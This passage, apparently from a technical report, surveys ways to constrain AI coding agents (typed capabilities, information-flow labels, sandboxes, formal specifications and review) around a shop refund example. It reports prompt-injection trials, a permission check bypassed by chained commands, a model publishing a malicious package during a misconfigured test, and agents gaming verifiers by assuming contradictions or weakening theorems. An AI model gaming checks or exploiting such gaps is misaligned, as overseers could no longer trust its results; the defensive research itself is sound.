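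Odersky and colleagues tested for leaks in a sample Scala project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, there was no injection and the user asked for the secrets, openly in five and by posing as someone with authority in six. Each model did all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in Classified containers and once with them as plain text.

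| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain text | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Classified | MiniMax M2.5, plain text | MiniMax M2.5, Classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 injection trials | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Leaks in 11 requests for secrets | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Legitimate tasks done correctly | 83.3% | 99.2% | 88.3% | 90.0% |

The container prevented all 13 leaks, ten of which came from users who asked for the secrets. Sonnet resisted every injection without help from types, so the injections were probably too easy to show much about that model. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves and checked only whether secrets appeared in the agent's output. The typing rule is a stronger reason to trust the container than these tests, because it also applies to attacks nobody has tried yet. Sonnet's higher success rate with Classified containers may be an artifact of the test set-up, since with plain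 text it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

TACIT was tested against 1,926 attacks written by others in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection. The tests covered four areas and two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. The benchmark counted one attack as successful, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel. The shop's policy would allow that, so it's fair to call it a scoring error.

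The protection also makes the agent's job harder, because the agent can't read the emails it works on. The researchers describe TACIT's success on legitimate tasks as comparable with that of CaMeL, the earlier system that plans everything before reading any data. With o4-mini-high, however, TACIT did worse than CaMeL in all four areas, completing 52.9% of office tasks compared with CaMeL's 81.4%. The results with Gemini were mixed.

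For ordinary customer service tasks, the researchers used the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the benchmark on which LACUNA did badly. Each figure is the average percentage of tasks solved over ten runs:

| Model | Airline, tool calling | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calling | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
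| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |

TACIT was slightly better every time. The compiler rejected between 0.3% and 7.9% of the agents' code, and agents usually fixed the problem in one or two attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax solved five fewer issues with TACIT (41.7%) than without it (43.3%).

Writing Scala therefore doesn't have to make an agent worse at customer service. But the functions that the paper lists for the airline and retail tests contain no Classified data or capture sets. So those tests show that models can write typed Scala, but they are weak evidence of how well models work under tight restrictions. The AgentDojo results are better evidence of that.

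### Limiting actions and the origin of data in Haskell

Haskell can restrict authority without capture checking, because its types already record effects. But the standard IO type allows everything from reading the clock to erasing a disk. In ELBA, by Zhou and colleagues, the programmer therefore defines a narrower effect type for each job.

Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry it writes must come from DBLP, a public database of computer science papers, so that the agent can't invent citations. The programmer gives it three functions with roughly these types:

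```haskell
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A DOI is a paper's permanent identifier, and a Bib is a bibliography entry. The agent must write a program of type `BibIO ()`, which returns nothing and can perform only the actions BibIO allows. Haskell's ordinary `writeFile` has an IO type, so the agent can't use it in the program.

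`Trusted` limits where the data may come from. It is an abstract type, so only the library containing it can create its values. The agent can get a `Trusted Bib` from `dblpFetchBib` and can sort or filter a list of them, but it can't make one from text it wrote. Since `appendToBibFile` accepts only `Trusted Bib` values, every entry in the file comes from DBLP.

Zhou and colleagues gave 100 bibliography tasks to an ELBA agent and to an ordinary agent with a web search tool, both running Claude Sonnet 5. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, and ELBA in none of 925. The ordinary agent also made about four times as many model calls. It wrote its citations from search results and memory, so part of the accuracy gap may come from ELBA's access to DBLP rather than its types. The types guarantee that the agent can't bypass DBLP, but not that a cited paper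 is relevant.

The same technique would close a gap in the shop's code. At present an agent can skip `refund` and write `pay(Receipt("A17", Amount(900000)))`, which pays out 9,000 dollars or euros without consulting the order. An abstract type in Scala would prevent this:

```scala
class Receipt private (val orderId: String, val refunded: Amount)

object Receipt:
  def refund(order: Order, amount: Amount): Receipt =
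    val left = Amount(order.paid.cents - alreadyRefunded(order).cents)
    new Receipt(order.id, smaller(amount, left))
```

The word `private` means that only code inside these two definitions can create a Receipt, so the agent has to call `refund`, which enforces a limit. The agent could still create an order with a huge payment and pass it to `refund`. Order therefore needs a private constructor too, so that orders can come only from `findOrder`.

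ELBA enforces rules about private or untrustworthy data with an existing Haskell library called LIO. LIO labels data with who may see it and which sources influenced it. As a program reads data, the program's own label changes to match, and LIO stops the program with an error if it then tries an action that its label doesn't allow. LIO makes these checks while the program runs. The type checker ensures that the agent's code can act only through LIO.

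Zhou and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's office-chat tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. All four models resisted the benchmark's attacks even without any policy, so the researchers tried something harsher. Whenever a subagent (an agent that another agent starts) read an attack, they replaced its task with the attacker's instructions. These are the totals for the four models:

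| | Attacks stopped | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without policies | 2,046 of 2,940 (70%) | 2,132 of 2,940 (73%) |
| With policies | 2,940 of 2,940 (100%) | 1,295 of 2,940 (44%) |

AgentDojo's scoring program flagged 29 runs as successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed all of them and found no violation of the policies.

Even when nobody attacked, policies cut the number of runs that ELBA completed from 64 to 37, though CaMeL completed only 20 with its own policies on. This happens because the policy lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the data it has just read. In the shop, an agent that has read a customer's complaint may therefore no longer pay that customer, even though making such payments is part of its job. An employee could approve the blocked payments, and would still have fewer to review than if every payment needed approval.

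### Bastion and permissions that can only shrink

TACIT and ELBA do not settle how much authority a particular agent should get for a particular task. Omar and colleagues address this question in their 2024 proposal for Bastion, which they describe as an operating system for safeguarded AI. In one of their examples, an agent that manages conservation projects could alter sensor data to hide habitat loss, or reveal the location of rare animals to poachers.

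In Bastion, a policy is a function from an agent and a task to a command type. The agent must write its plan as a value of that type. Like Zhou and colleagues' `Trusted`, the type is abstract, so the agent can build plans only from the commands that the policy supplies. For example, a file policy supplies commands to read and write, along with the list of folders where those commands work.

The policy chooses the folders in two stages. An ordinary access list gives the agent's maximum permissions. Then another AI, trained to grant as little as possible, reads the task and names permissions to remove. If B is the agent's baseline and R is what the other AI wants to remove, the agent gets

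B \ R, the members of B that are not in R

For the shop's refund agent, B might be {orders, refunds, customer addresses}. If the task is to refund a damaged lamp, the other AI might choose R = {customer addresses}, leaving {orders, refunds}. Whatever it chooses, B \ R is a subset of B, so a confused or manipulated AI could withhold something the agent needs or fail to remove anything, but it couldn't add a permission. The shop therefore has to get the baseline right, but it doesn't have to trust the other AI to keep the agent within it.

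Omar and colleagues planned to write Bastion in F\*, a language whose types can include proofs, so that people could also prove that a set of commands respects its limits. The proposal describes the architecture of a planned prototype and reports no working system or measurements. ELBA has since implemented part of the idea by letting an agent give a subagent stricter limits than its own, but not looser ones.

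### Rules about the order of actions

Some policies depend on the order of actions. For example, the shop might let an agent pay customers only after it has asked an employee. A list of allowed effects can't express this, because it would include both asking and paying regardless of their order.

ETAS, the language for agent systems by Tan and colleagues, has rules for this purpose. In its notation, the shop would write `Approval.request >> Payment.send`. This rule forbids any payment before the first request for approval. However, one request is enough to permit every later payment, whatever the employee answers. The program therefore has to test the reply, and the system that makes the payment has to check that the employee approved that particular payment.

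The ETAS compiler works out which sequences of actions a program could produce. If all of them obey the rule, the program needs no further check, and if none do, the compiler rejects it. If only some do, ETAS adds a monitor that follows the program as it runs and stops it before a forbidden action. The rules also apply to code in other functions and agents. Tan and colleagues cite a case in which the coding tool Goose required approval for certain tools, but an agent it had started ran one without approval.

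ETAS also counts an action when a test version of the program only simulates it. The shop could therefore find a missing approval in a dry run, before any money moves.

The evidence that ETAS enforces its rules is encouraging but limited. The researchers tested part of a coding agent in ten scenarios, using scripted model replies. As they expected, it finished four and refused to continue in the other six. They also tested the compiler on six short programs, and it accepted the two correct ones and rejected the four with deliberate faults.

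### The trusted base and what it can't prevent

The trusted base consists of the parts that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. With TACIT, the shop doesn't have to trust the agent, its model or anything the agent reads. It does have to trust:

- the Scala compiler, with capture checking and safe mode
- TACIT's library and every other library marked `@assumeSafe`
- the software that runs the compiled code
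- the local model that reads classified data

The agent must also have no way to act outside the system that restricts it. Coding agents usually come with their own tools for reading files and running commands, which bypass TACIT. The project's GitHub documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends turning these tools off. ETAS's proofs likewise assume that every outside action goes through its own run-time system.

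The compiler is probably the weakest part for now. In *What's in the Box*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025) give the theory behind the current version of capture checking and prove it sound with the proof assistant Lean. They developed it partly because an earlier way of tracking capabilities inside lists and other containers had several soundness errors. Their proof covers a small formal language, not the compiler, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own proof. Scala's developers describe capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable". But it is practical to adopt. Xu and colleagues converted Scala's standard collections library by changing less than 5% of its about 30,000 lines.

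In March 2026, TACIT still searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, with a plan to switch soon to the compiler's safe mode, according to lampepfl. Searching text is a weaker safeguard because a programmer has to think of every forbidden pattern in advance.

Even a perfect trusted base leaves some harm possible. Scala's rules don't apply to other programs the agent starts, so the only protection there is the list of programs the agent is allowed to start. Pure code can still run forever, use up memory, or reveal a little about classified data through how long it takes to run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that richer types could limit resource use, but ELBA doesn't have them. An agent can also misuse a capability it legitimately holds, for instance by using `pay` to refund the wrong customer.

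Someone also has to write the policies. TACIT's reusable parts take about 1,000 lines of Scala, and describing the functions for a new area such as airline bookings takes a few hundred more. Agents can draft these descriptions, but a person should review them, because a mistake in them affects everything the agent does afterwards. Deciding which data counts as classified is harder to delegate, and the shop would have to revisit that decision whenever it stored something new.

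### Sandboxes and permission prompts

Most coding agents rely on two older safeguards. A sandbox runs the agent's code in an environment that can reach only certain folders and websites. Permission rules allow some commands, forbid others and require the user's approval for the rest.

Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer files and contact its model's provider because its job requires both. It reads a customer's address and includes the address in its next message to the model.

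| Safeguard | What it controls | Whether it stops this leak |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One command at a time | Only if the user notices |
| Permission rules | The text of a command | No, because both actions are allowed |
| Sandbox | Everything the program does | No, because both actions are allowed |
| Capture checking with Classified data | Each value and function | Yes, because the address never leaves its container |

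Odersky and colleagues stress that a sandbox can block access to a file or the network, but can't keep data from moving between two resources it permits.

Rules about the text of commands are also weak because different commands can do the same thing. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault in Claude Code from March 2026, when the tool checked only the first of several commands joined on one line. A rule against reading a file may also miss a short Python program that opens it. Typed code avoids this problem because access to the file requires a capability, however the agent writes the request. People also tire of approval prompts, and a long command is hard to judge even for someone paying attention.

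Unlike types, sandboxes work with any language, contain outside programs, and still hold if the compiler has a bug. However, they need to be configured correctly. Tan and colleagues describe a security test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had information that it was in an offline simulation. But a configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to the public index of Python software.

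Each approach blocks some access that the other would allow, so an agent that handles customers' data should have both, with typed code running inside a sandbox. For an agent that only edits a repository without secrets, the sandbox alone is probably enough. Typed capabilities are worth the extra work when the same agent must read private data and act on the outside world, as the shop's refund agent does.

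## Stating and proving more than ordinary types can say

Capabilities can keep the shop's agent from publishing customer data, but they don't limit how much money it refunds. To limit that, the shop has to state a rule about amounts in a form that a tool can check.

### From types to proofs

Suppose a customer paid 80 euros for an order and has already had 30 back, so 50 are left. The customer now asks for another 60. The plain type Amount accepts a receipt for 60 euros, because 60 euros is an amount of money. A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type. For the amount x on the receipt, the shop could write:

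{x : Amount | x ≤ paid − refunded}

This type contains every Amount no larger than the payment minus earlier refunds. For this order the limit is 50, so 60 doesn't belong to the type.

The checker runs before any customer asks for anything, so it has to show that the condition holds for every order. It usually does this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Suppose an agent's function refunds whatever the customer asks for. The solver looks for numbers that make all three of these lines true:

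- refunded ≤ paid
- x = asked
- x > paid − refunded

It finds some, such as paid = 80, refunded = 30 and asked = 60, so the checker rejects the function. If the function returns the smaller of the two amounts instead, the second line becomes x = min(asked, paid − refunded), and no numbers satisfy all three, which proves the rule for every possible order.

Refinement types are one step on a ladder of increasingly expressive statements:

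| Kind of statement | What it can require of a refund | What somebody has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary type | The result is an Amount | A signature |
| Refinement type | The result is no more than what is left | A condition on a value |
| Contract in Dafny or Verus | The customer gets the amount asked for if enough is left | Conditions on inputs and results, and hints for the solver |
| Dependent type in Lean | Any property that mathematics can express | The statement and usually a step-by-step proof |

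Dafny is a language with contracts built in, and Verus adds them to Rust. A contract lists what must be true when a function is called and what must be true when it returns. If the function contains a loop, somebody usually also has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. For a loop that adds up earlier refunds, the invariant would be that the running total equals the sum of the refunds read so far.

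Lean's dependent types can contain any value or expression. In Lean, a mathematical statement is itself a type and a proof is a value of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. Here is a Lean function that must return an amount together with a proof that the amount is right:

```lean
def refund (paid refunded asked : Nat) :
    { x : Nat // x = min asked (paid - refunded) } :=
  ⟨min asked (paid - refunded), rfl⟩
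```

The last word, `rfl`, is the proof. It works when two expressions are equal by definition, and these are, because the function repeats the formula in its type. A proof adds little in such a simple case. It is more useful when the right result is easier to describe than to compute, as with an efficient search through millions of refunds.

AI models have had more trouble writing verified code in languages that leave more of the work to them. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) specifies the same 77 textbook algorithms in three languages and tests whether models can write code that passes verification. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Dafny hides memory management and leaves most of the proving to the solver. In Verus the model also has to deal with memory, and in Lean it has to find the proof steps.

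### A specification that refunding nothing satisfies

The shop's rule looks like this as a Dafny contract, where `nat` means a whole number that isn't negative, `requires` introduces a condition on the inputs and `ensures` one on the result:

```dafny
method Refund(paid: nat, refunded: nat, asked: nat) returns (x: nat)
  requires refunded <= paid
  ensures x <= paid - refunded
{
  x := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, although it never refunds anything. Zero is never more than what is left, so the function satisfies its specification for every order. The shop has forbidden refunds that are too large without requiring any refund at all. It needs another clause:

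```dafny
  ensures asked <= paid - refunded ==> x == asked
```

The arrow means "implies". A customer who asks for 20 euros must now get 20, so Dafny rejects the function that always returns zero. But the request for 60 still has no definite answer, because any refund from 0 to 50 satisfies both clauses. A third clause settles it:

```dafny
  ensures asked > paid - refunded ==> x == paid - refunded
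```

This caps the refund at 50. A shop that would rather refuse oversized requests would end the clause with `x == 0`. Dafny can check either version, but someone at the shop has to choose which one to use.

Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

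### How well agents prove code correct

Proving programs correct used to need specialists. Teams have built a verified operating system kernel and a verified C compiler this way. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, still called the practice "a bit of a fringe pursuit" but expected AI to bring it into the mainstream. A few months earlier, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, had asked models to write programs for 12,504 specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

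Results in Lean have since improved greatly. The early scores below come from a comparison in *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026). The later ones are the best results from *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026).

| Lean benchmark | Early best score | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, 161 short functions | 8.7% | 100% |
| VERINA, 189 functions | 3.2% | 100% |
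| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | 11.7% | 93.5% |

The comparison overstates the newer system's advantage because Yao and colleagues supplied a correct program for every task and asked only for the proof. In the early AlgoVeri result, for example, the model also had to write the program. The newer system also had better models and more attempts. Still, proofs about small functions have become cheap. With the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system proved all 189 VERINA problems for $80.30, or about 42 cents each.

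Whole codebases are harder to verify. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) assembled 43 codebases with 2,705 specifications in *Vero* and asked agents to write both the code and the proofs. One specification, for a bank ledger, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 codebases. Most of the specifications it failed to prove depended on facts about many functions at once, which it hadn't found. Yao and colleagues' system finished 26 of the 43 codebases when it had to write only the proofs.

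A team with existing code would want to prove properties of that code. Li and Wang tested whether models can do this by automatically translating 159 existing Rust programs into Lean and writing a specification for each by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the programs correct, while the older Opus 4.5 proved 3.8%. Opus 5.5 proved half of the larger programs correct.

However, these proofs concern idealised programs, because the translation replaces most of the computer's limited numbers with mathematical ones that have no maximum size or rounding error. A Scala Int can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding to a number near that limit can produce a negative result, which a proof about ideal numbers wouldn't rule out.

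Agents also cheat, and Yao and colleagues often saw ordinary coding agents assume the result as an axiom or weaken the theorem when a problem was hard. In the AlgoVeri tests, Gemini 3 Flash got 55.8% of its Dafny programs past the verifier, but Zhao, Yang and colleagues accepted only 40.3%. Some of the programs that passed the verifier but were rejected had assumed a contradiction, from which anything follows, and some used a simpler algorithm than the task required. The specification therefore needs the same protection as the shop's agreed types. Before checking an agent's work, Ye and colleagues take a fresh version of the project and copy in only the parts the agent is allowed to edit.

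### Whether saying what is meant is now the harder part

AI now writes machine-checked proofs of theorems that had been open for decades. But unlike a refund policy, a famous theorem usually comes with a precise statement that experts have studied for years.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much a good statement is worth in ordinary programming. They added formal specifications to 500 real issues from Python projects and gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions:

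| What the agent had | Issues resolved, judged by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with a specification it wrote itself | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. The agent did no better when it wrote its own specification, but giving it a correct one removed about two-thirds of the failures. The process that produced the correct specifications had access to the real fix and the hidden tests, so they probably contained information a team wouldn't have at the start, although the researchers screened them for names and details that gave away the fix.

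The tests also overstated how often the agent was right. When another model searched for inputs on which the agent's patch and the known fix behaved differently, the score for the issue alone fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. So nearly a third of the patches that passed their tests were wrong on some input.

Ma and colleagues then examined specifications that the agent wrote without having to fix anything. Only 56% passed their audit. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification described some functions correctly but left out others that the issue involved. The shop's three clauses have the same fault, because they specify the amount of the refund but don't require the program to record that it was made, so the same customer could get the money again.

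People make mistakes in specifications as well. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used agents to audit CLEVER and found flaws in the human-written specifications for 80 of its 161 problems. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. In 48 cases the cause was a slip in writing Lean. The most common slip was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". With this slip in its second clause, the shop's specification would require every customer to ask for no more than what is left, so no program could satisfy it when someone asked for 60 euros.

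A successful proof often doesn't reveal such errors. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications. If the October score of 100% on CLEVER was based on the original specifications, many of those proofs proved something other than what the task asked for.

For single functions, then, stating the goal has become harder than proving that the code meets it. Both tasks are still hard for whole codebases, since the best agent left 16 of Vero's 43 unfinished even though people had reviewed the specifications it received.

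### How agents edit proof repositories

Agents' habits make this worse, because they tend to prove statements that people are still changing. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) studied nine public Lean projects in which mathematicians formalised proofs, including one on Fermat's Last Theorem. At each of more than 6,000 commits (saved changes), they gave three agents the project as it stood, asked them to "take the next step", and compared the agents' edits with what people did next.

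| | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of definitions added, changed or removed | 1.90% | 0.95% | 0.64% | 0.30% |
| Definitions removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |
| Median size of a change to a definition, in characters | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Changes made where there was a marked gap | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |

In these projects, a definition can be a theorem or a smaller step in a proof. People removed between 8 and 86 times as many definitions as the agents did. They also made small changes to connected parts of a proof, while agents inserted large blocks of text in isolated places. In the refund code, a person might notice that two functions both calculate the amount left and merge them, while an agent with these habits would keep both and write a third.

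The marked gaps are places where someone wrote `sorry`, which makes Lean temporarily accept a missing proof, much as `???` does in Scala for a missing implementation. People often leave a gap because they expect to change the statement, but agents treated the gaps as requests for help. Among the definitions with gaps that agents chose to edit, between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 48% (Claude) later got a new signature. In those cases, the agent had probably been proving the wrong statement.

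The vague instruction surely encouraged this behaviour, since a `sorry` is the clearest sign of unfinished work in a Lean project. A more specific request might remove much of the difference. The three models are also several generations old, and for Claude the difference in the overall share of edits wasn't statistically significant. The lack of deletions differs from Wynter's experiment, in which agents deleted whole features, probably because a deletion there cleared an error report, while in the Lean projects it would usually have gained the agent nothing. A team can reduce the problem by marking which statements are final and telling the agent to leave the other gaps alone.

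### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested before anyone writes the program. The simplest way is to list some examples, including wrong results, and see which ones it allows. Here are five for the order with 50 euros left:

| Customer asks for | Refund | Correct? | First clause alone | All three clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| 60 | 60 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
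| 20 | 20 | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| 20 | 0 | No | Allows | Rejects |
| 20 | 50 | No | Allows | Rejects |

Lahiri recommends generating the wrong results automatically by altering the correct ones, then measuring what fraction the specification rejects. Here, the first clause alone rejects one of the three wrong results. Checking a specification against examples is more reliable than asking a model whether it is correct. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed its own specifications in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), it approved 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong.

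Another method is to write deliberately wrong programs, such as the function that always returns zero, and confirm that the verifier rejects them. Ma and colleagues required each of their specifications to reject the original faulty code. They also changed one operator at a time in the correct program to see whether the verifier rejected the result. A change that the verifier accepts doesn't always reveal a gap in the specification. If the refund function tests `asked < left` instead of `asked <= left`, it still returns the right amount, because the two tests differ only when `asked` equals `left`, and then returning either one gives the same result.

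A team can also remove each clause of a specification in turn and look for a bad program that then gets through. If there is none, the clause may be redundant. If a specification seems impossible for any program to satisfy, an agent can try to prove that it is. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents did this for 12 specifications in VERINA.

These methods can't find a rule that nobody thought of, so someone who knows the business should read the specification in plain language. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) describes a tool that helps with this. One model translates the formal text back into English without being given the original requirement, and another compares the translation with that requirement. Giving the second model the formal text as well made its judgments 1.4 to 4.5 points worse.

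For the refund, the translation might be "The customer gets the amount asked for, or whatever is left of the payment if that is less." The manager could then point out that the shop doesn't refund postage. No test of the three clauses would have revealed this, because they don't mention postage.

The manager may find examples even easier. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs produce different results and prompts the user to say what should happen. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

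### Letting the agent draft the specification

Agents already write good specifications for small functions, which is the best argument for letting them write the first draft. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 98.8% of the CLEVER problems over several attempts, while people had made errors in about half. The agents judged what was acceptable, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. Claude also made different mistakes from people. It rarely got the notation wrong but sometimes left out a condition, which a list of examples has a good chance of revealing.

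The main argument against it, which also applies to tests that an agent writes for its own code, is that the specification and the code can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will then succeed. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which tests agents on 400 problems in four languages, found that a verifier can approve code that misses requirements for this reason. An agent that reads existing code may also copy the code's mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) has a category for specifications with errors copied from faulty code. If the shop's current function ignores earlier refunds, an agent could write a specification that accurately describes that behaviour and then prove that the code meets it.

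The second problem is easier to avoid. The agent can draft the specification from the written request before it sees any code, which is how the system in that study begins. A different agent can then write the program. Neither step helps if the request is unclear, so a person still has to approve the examples and the plain-language version. The environment should then lock the formal text.

This is a lot of work for a page that displays the shop's opening hours. The function that decides how much money to send needs three short clauses and perhaps ten examples, and the shop can reuse them every time an agent rewrites the code.

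## What the human reviewer has to check

Once the type checker has accepted a proposal, the reviewer can stop looking for misspelled names and missing arguments. Most of the remaining faults concern what the code means, and they usually sit in a few lines of a long edit. It makes sense to begin with the parts that are short and that affect everything else:

1. Changed types and signatures. The checker tested the rest of the edit against them, so if they are wrong, its approval means little.
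2. New escape hatches, which mark the places the checker skipped.
3. New effects, such as a function that could only read the refund log before and can now send email.
4. The specification and the tests. They should describe what the shop asked for, and the agent should not have weakened them.
5. The risky parts of the body. In a shop, these are mainly the lines that handle money, delete data or decide who may see what.

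If the reviewer finds a serious problem at any step, they should send the edit back to the agent at once, because fixing it will probably change everything further down the list.

### A refund edit that type-checks and is wrong

Suppose the shop decides to keep a 10% fee when customers return something only because they no longer want it. An agent proposes this:

```scala
enum Reason:
  case Damaged, Late, Unwanted

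def refund(order: Order, amount: Amount, reason: Reason = Reason.Damaged): Receipt =
  val left = Amount(order.paid.cents - alreadyRefunded(order).cents)
  val due = smaller(amount, left)
  val fee = if reason == Reason.Unwanted then due.cents / 10 else 0
  Receipt(order.id, Amount(due.cents - fee))
```

The agent also adds a test in which an unwanted return of a 5,000-cent order produces a receipt for 4,500 cents. The code compiles and every test passes.

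The reviewer finds the first fault in the signature. The new parameter is right, but it shouldn't have a default value. The default lets existing calls to `refund` compile without a reason and treats all of those returns as damaged goods, so customers who use the website would never pay the fee. Once the reviewer has the default removed, the compiler rejects those calls and lists them, so somebody can supply the missing reasons.

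The next two steps take seconds. There are no new escape hatches, and the capture set of `refund` still contains only the refund log. In ordinary Scala, without capture checking, the reviewer would have to look at which functions the body calls.

A person needs to check the specification because it includes a guarantee that customers get the full amount they ask for whenever enough is left, which is no longer true of unwanted returns. The new test is correct but covers only a single refund, so the reviewer should also check what happens when the same customer asks for another.

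The body shows that the receipt records 4,500 cents, so `alreadyRefunded` returns 4,500 and the order seems to have 500 left to refund. The customer asks for the 500 and gets 450, then asks for the last 50 and gets 45. After three requests, the shop has refunded 4,995 of the 5,000 cents and kept a fee of 5. One remedy is to record the fee separately on the receipt so that `alreadyRefunded` can count it, but a person has to approve this because it changes an agreed type.

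### Control without reading the code

This order of review assumes the reviewer can read code. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a project whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents built her a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

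She described each feature and approved the agent's approach. The agent then wrote the code, and after the tests passed, a second agent reviewed it without access to the first agent's conversation. Finally, she tried the feature on a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without showing any model the others' answers.

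Agents wrote and reviewed the code, but she kept control at a few points where their work would have lasting effects. She decided what went into production and which lessons went into the rulebook that the main coding agent read at the start of every session. The agents had no access to production data.

When a check or a reviewing agent found a real fault, the agents looked for similar faults elsewhere and added tests where they were useful. Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting collection of checks with four outside references, including well-known lists of common security weaknesses. The project already had checks for 69 of the 84 items. This coverage doesn't show that the platform was secure, and the researchers don't report how many bugs the reviewing agents found.

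They do describe what the checks missed:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks didn't lower it.
- A monitor mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

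A type checker can mislead people in the same way. If a changed setting makes it skip the folder that contains `refund`, it still prints "no errors". The shop's automated check should therefore report how many files it examined and fail if that number drops unexpectedly.

The study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison, so it can't show that her process reduced the number of faults. It is better evidence of how automated checks fail than of whether someone who can't read code can safely run such a system.

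### What pull-request records show

Four studies used GitHub records to examine what happened to agents' work on a larger scale. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests that people made using Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same people made without it. The three later studies used the AIDev dataset, whose agent pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, counted merges in a larger sample. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a merged one.

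| What the researchers counted | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, Claude Code only | 475 of 567 (83.8%) | 516 of 567 (91.0%) | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Merged, five agents | 76.8% of 31,268 | 82.8% of 6,135 | Pham and Ghaleb |
| At least one human reviewer, in projects with both kinds | 30% of 9,616 | 31% of 5,574 | Calculated from Duma and colleagues |
| Needed a fix within 30 days of merging | 74 of 2,012 (3.7%) | 95 of 4,063 (2.3%) | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |

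None of these figures measures how well anybody reviewed the code. A merge records a maintainer's decision, and maintainers have accepted plenty of agents' code that contains `any`. Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Of the 92 Claude Code pull requests that maintainers turned down, 59 had no explanation, only four had a recorded technical fault, and five existed only to trigger automated checks. The gap of about seven points therefore doesn't measure how many bad edits reviewers caught. In both groups, half of the merged pull requests went in within about an hour and a quarter, which is enough time to read a small edit carefully but doesn't show that anyone did.

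The figures for fixes are closer to a measure of quality. Within the same projects, the odds that a merge would need a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), or about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges. But the count includes only faults that somebody noticed and repaired within 30 days. The difference could mean that reviewers missed more faults in agents' work, or that the work contained more to begin with.

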